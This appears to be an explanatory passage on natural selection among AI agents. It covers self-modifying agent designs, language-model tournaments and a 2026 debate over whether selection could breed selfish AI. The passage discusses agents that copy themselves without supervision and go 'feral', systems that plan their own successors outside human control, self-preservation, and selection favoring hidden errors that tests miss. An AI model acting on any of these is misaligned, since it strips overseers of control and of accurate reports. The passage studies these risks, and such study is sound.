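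Some newer systems let agents control more of the evolutionary process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which even the procedure for making modifications can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution using the record of whole lineages instead of single agents. Editing the improvement procedure doesn't by itself let an agent choose the goal, but it leaves people in control of one fewer step.

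### Selection among agents in use

The closest recent evidence comes from laboratory populations of language models, and it doesn't consistently show selfishness spreading. In the tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, a defecting model took over only when matches were likely to be short. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, having a language model rewrite the agents may have improved them even without selection. What spreads can therefore depend on the rules of the contest and how offspring are made, as well as on the agents' traits. Researchers set the rules in both experiments and could stop the run, so the experiments are closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild.

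The debate continued in 2026. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. He finds this a better reason for concern than the more common argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet* responds to a new journal article on AI evolution by three specialists in evolutionary biology and AI.

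Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed freely. Even then, the two philosophers think that highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection, which would remove the Darwinian mechanism without returning control to people.

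These arguments do not rest on measurements of agents in use. To test them, researchers could follow successive versions of commercial agents, record why companies kept or withdrew each one, and check whether traits such as concealing errors became more common. They would need tests that played no part in those decisions, because selection could favor agents with traits that the companies' own tests miss.
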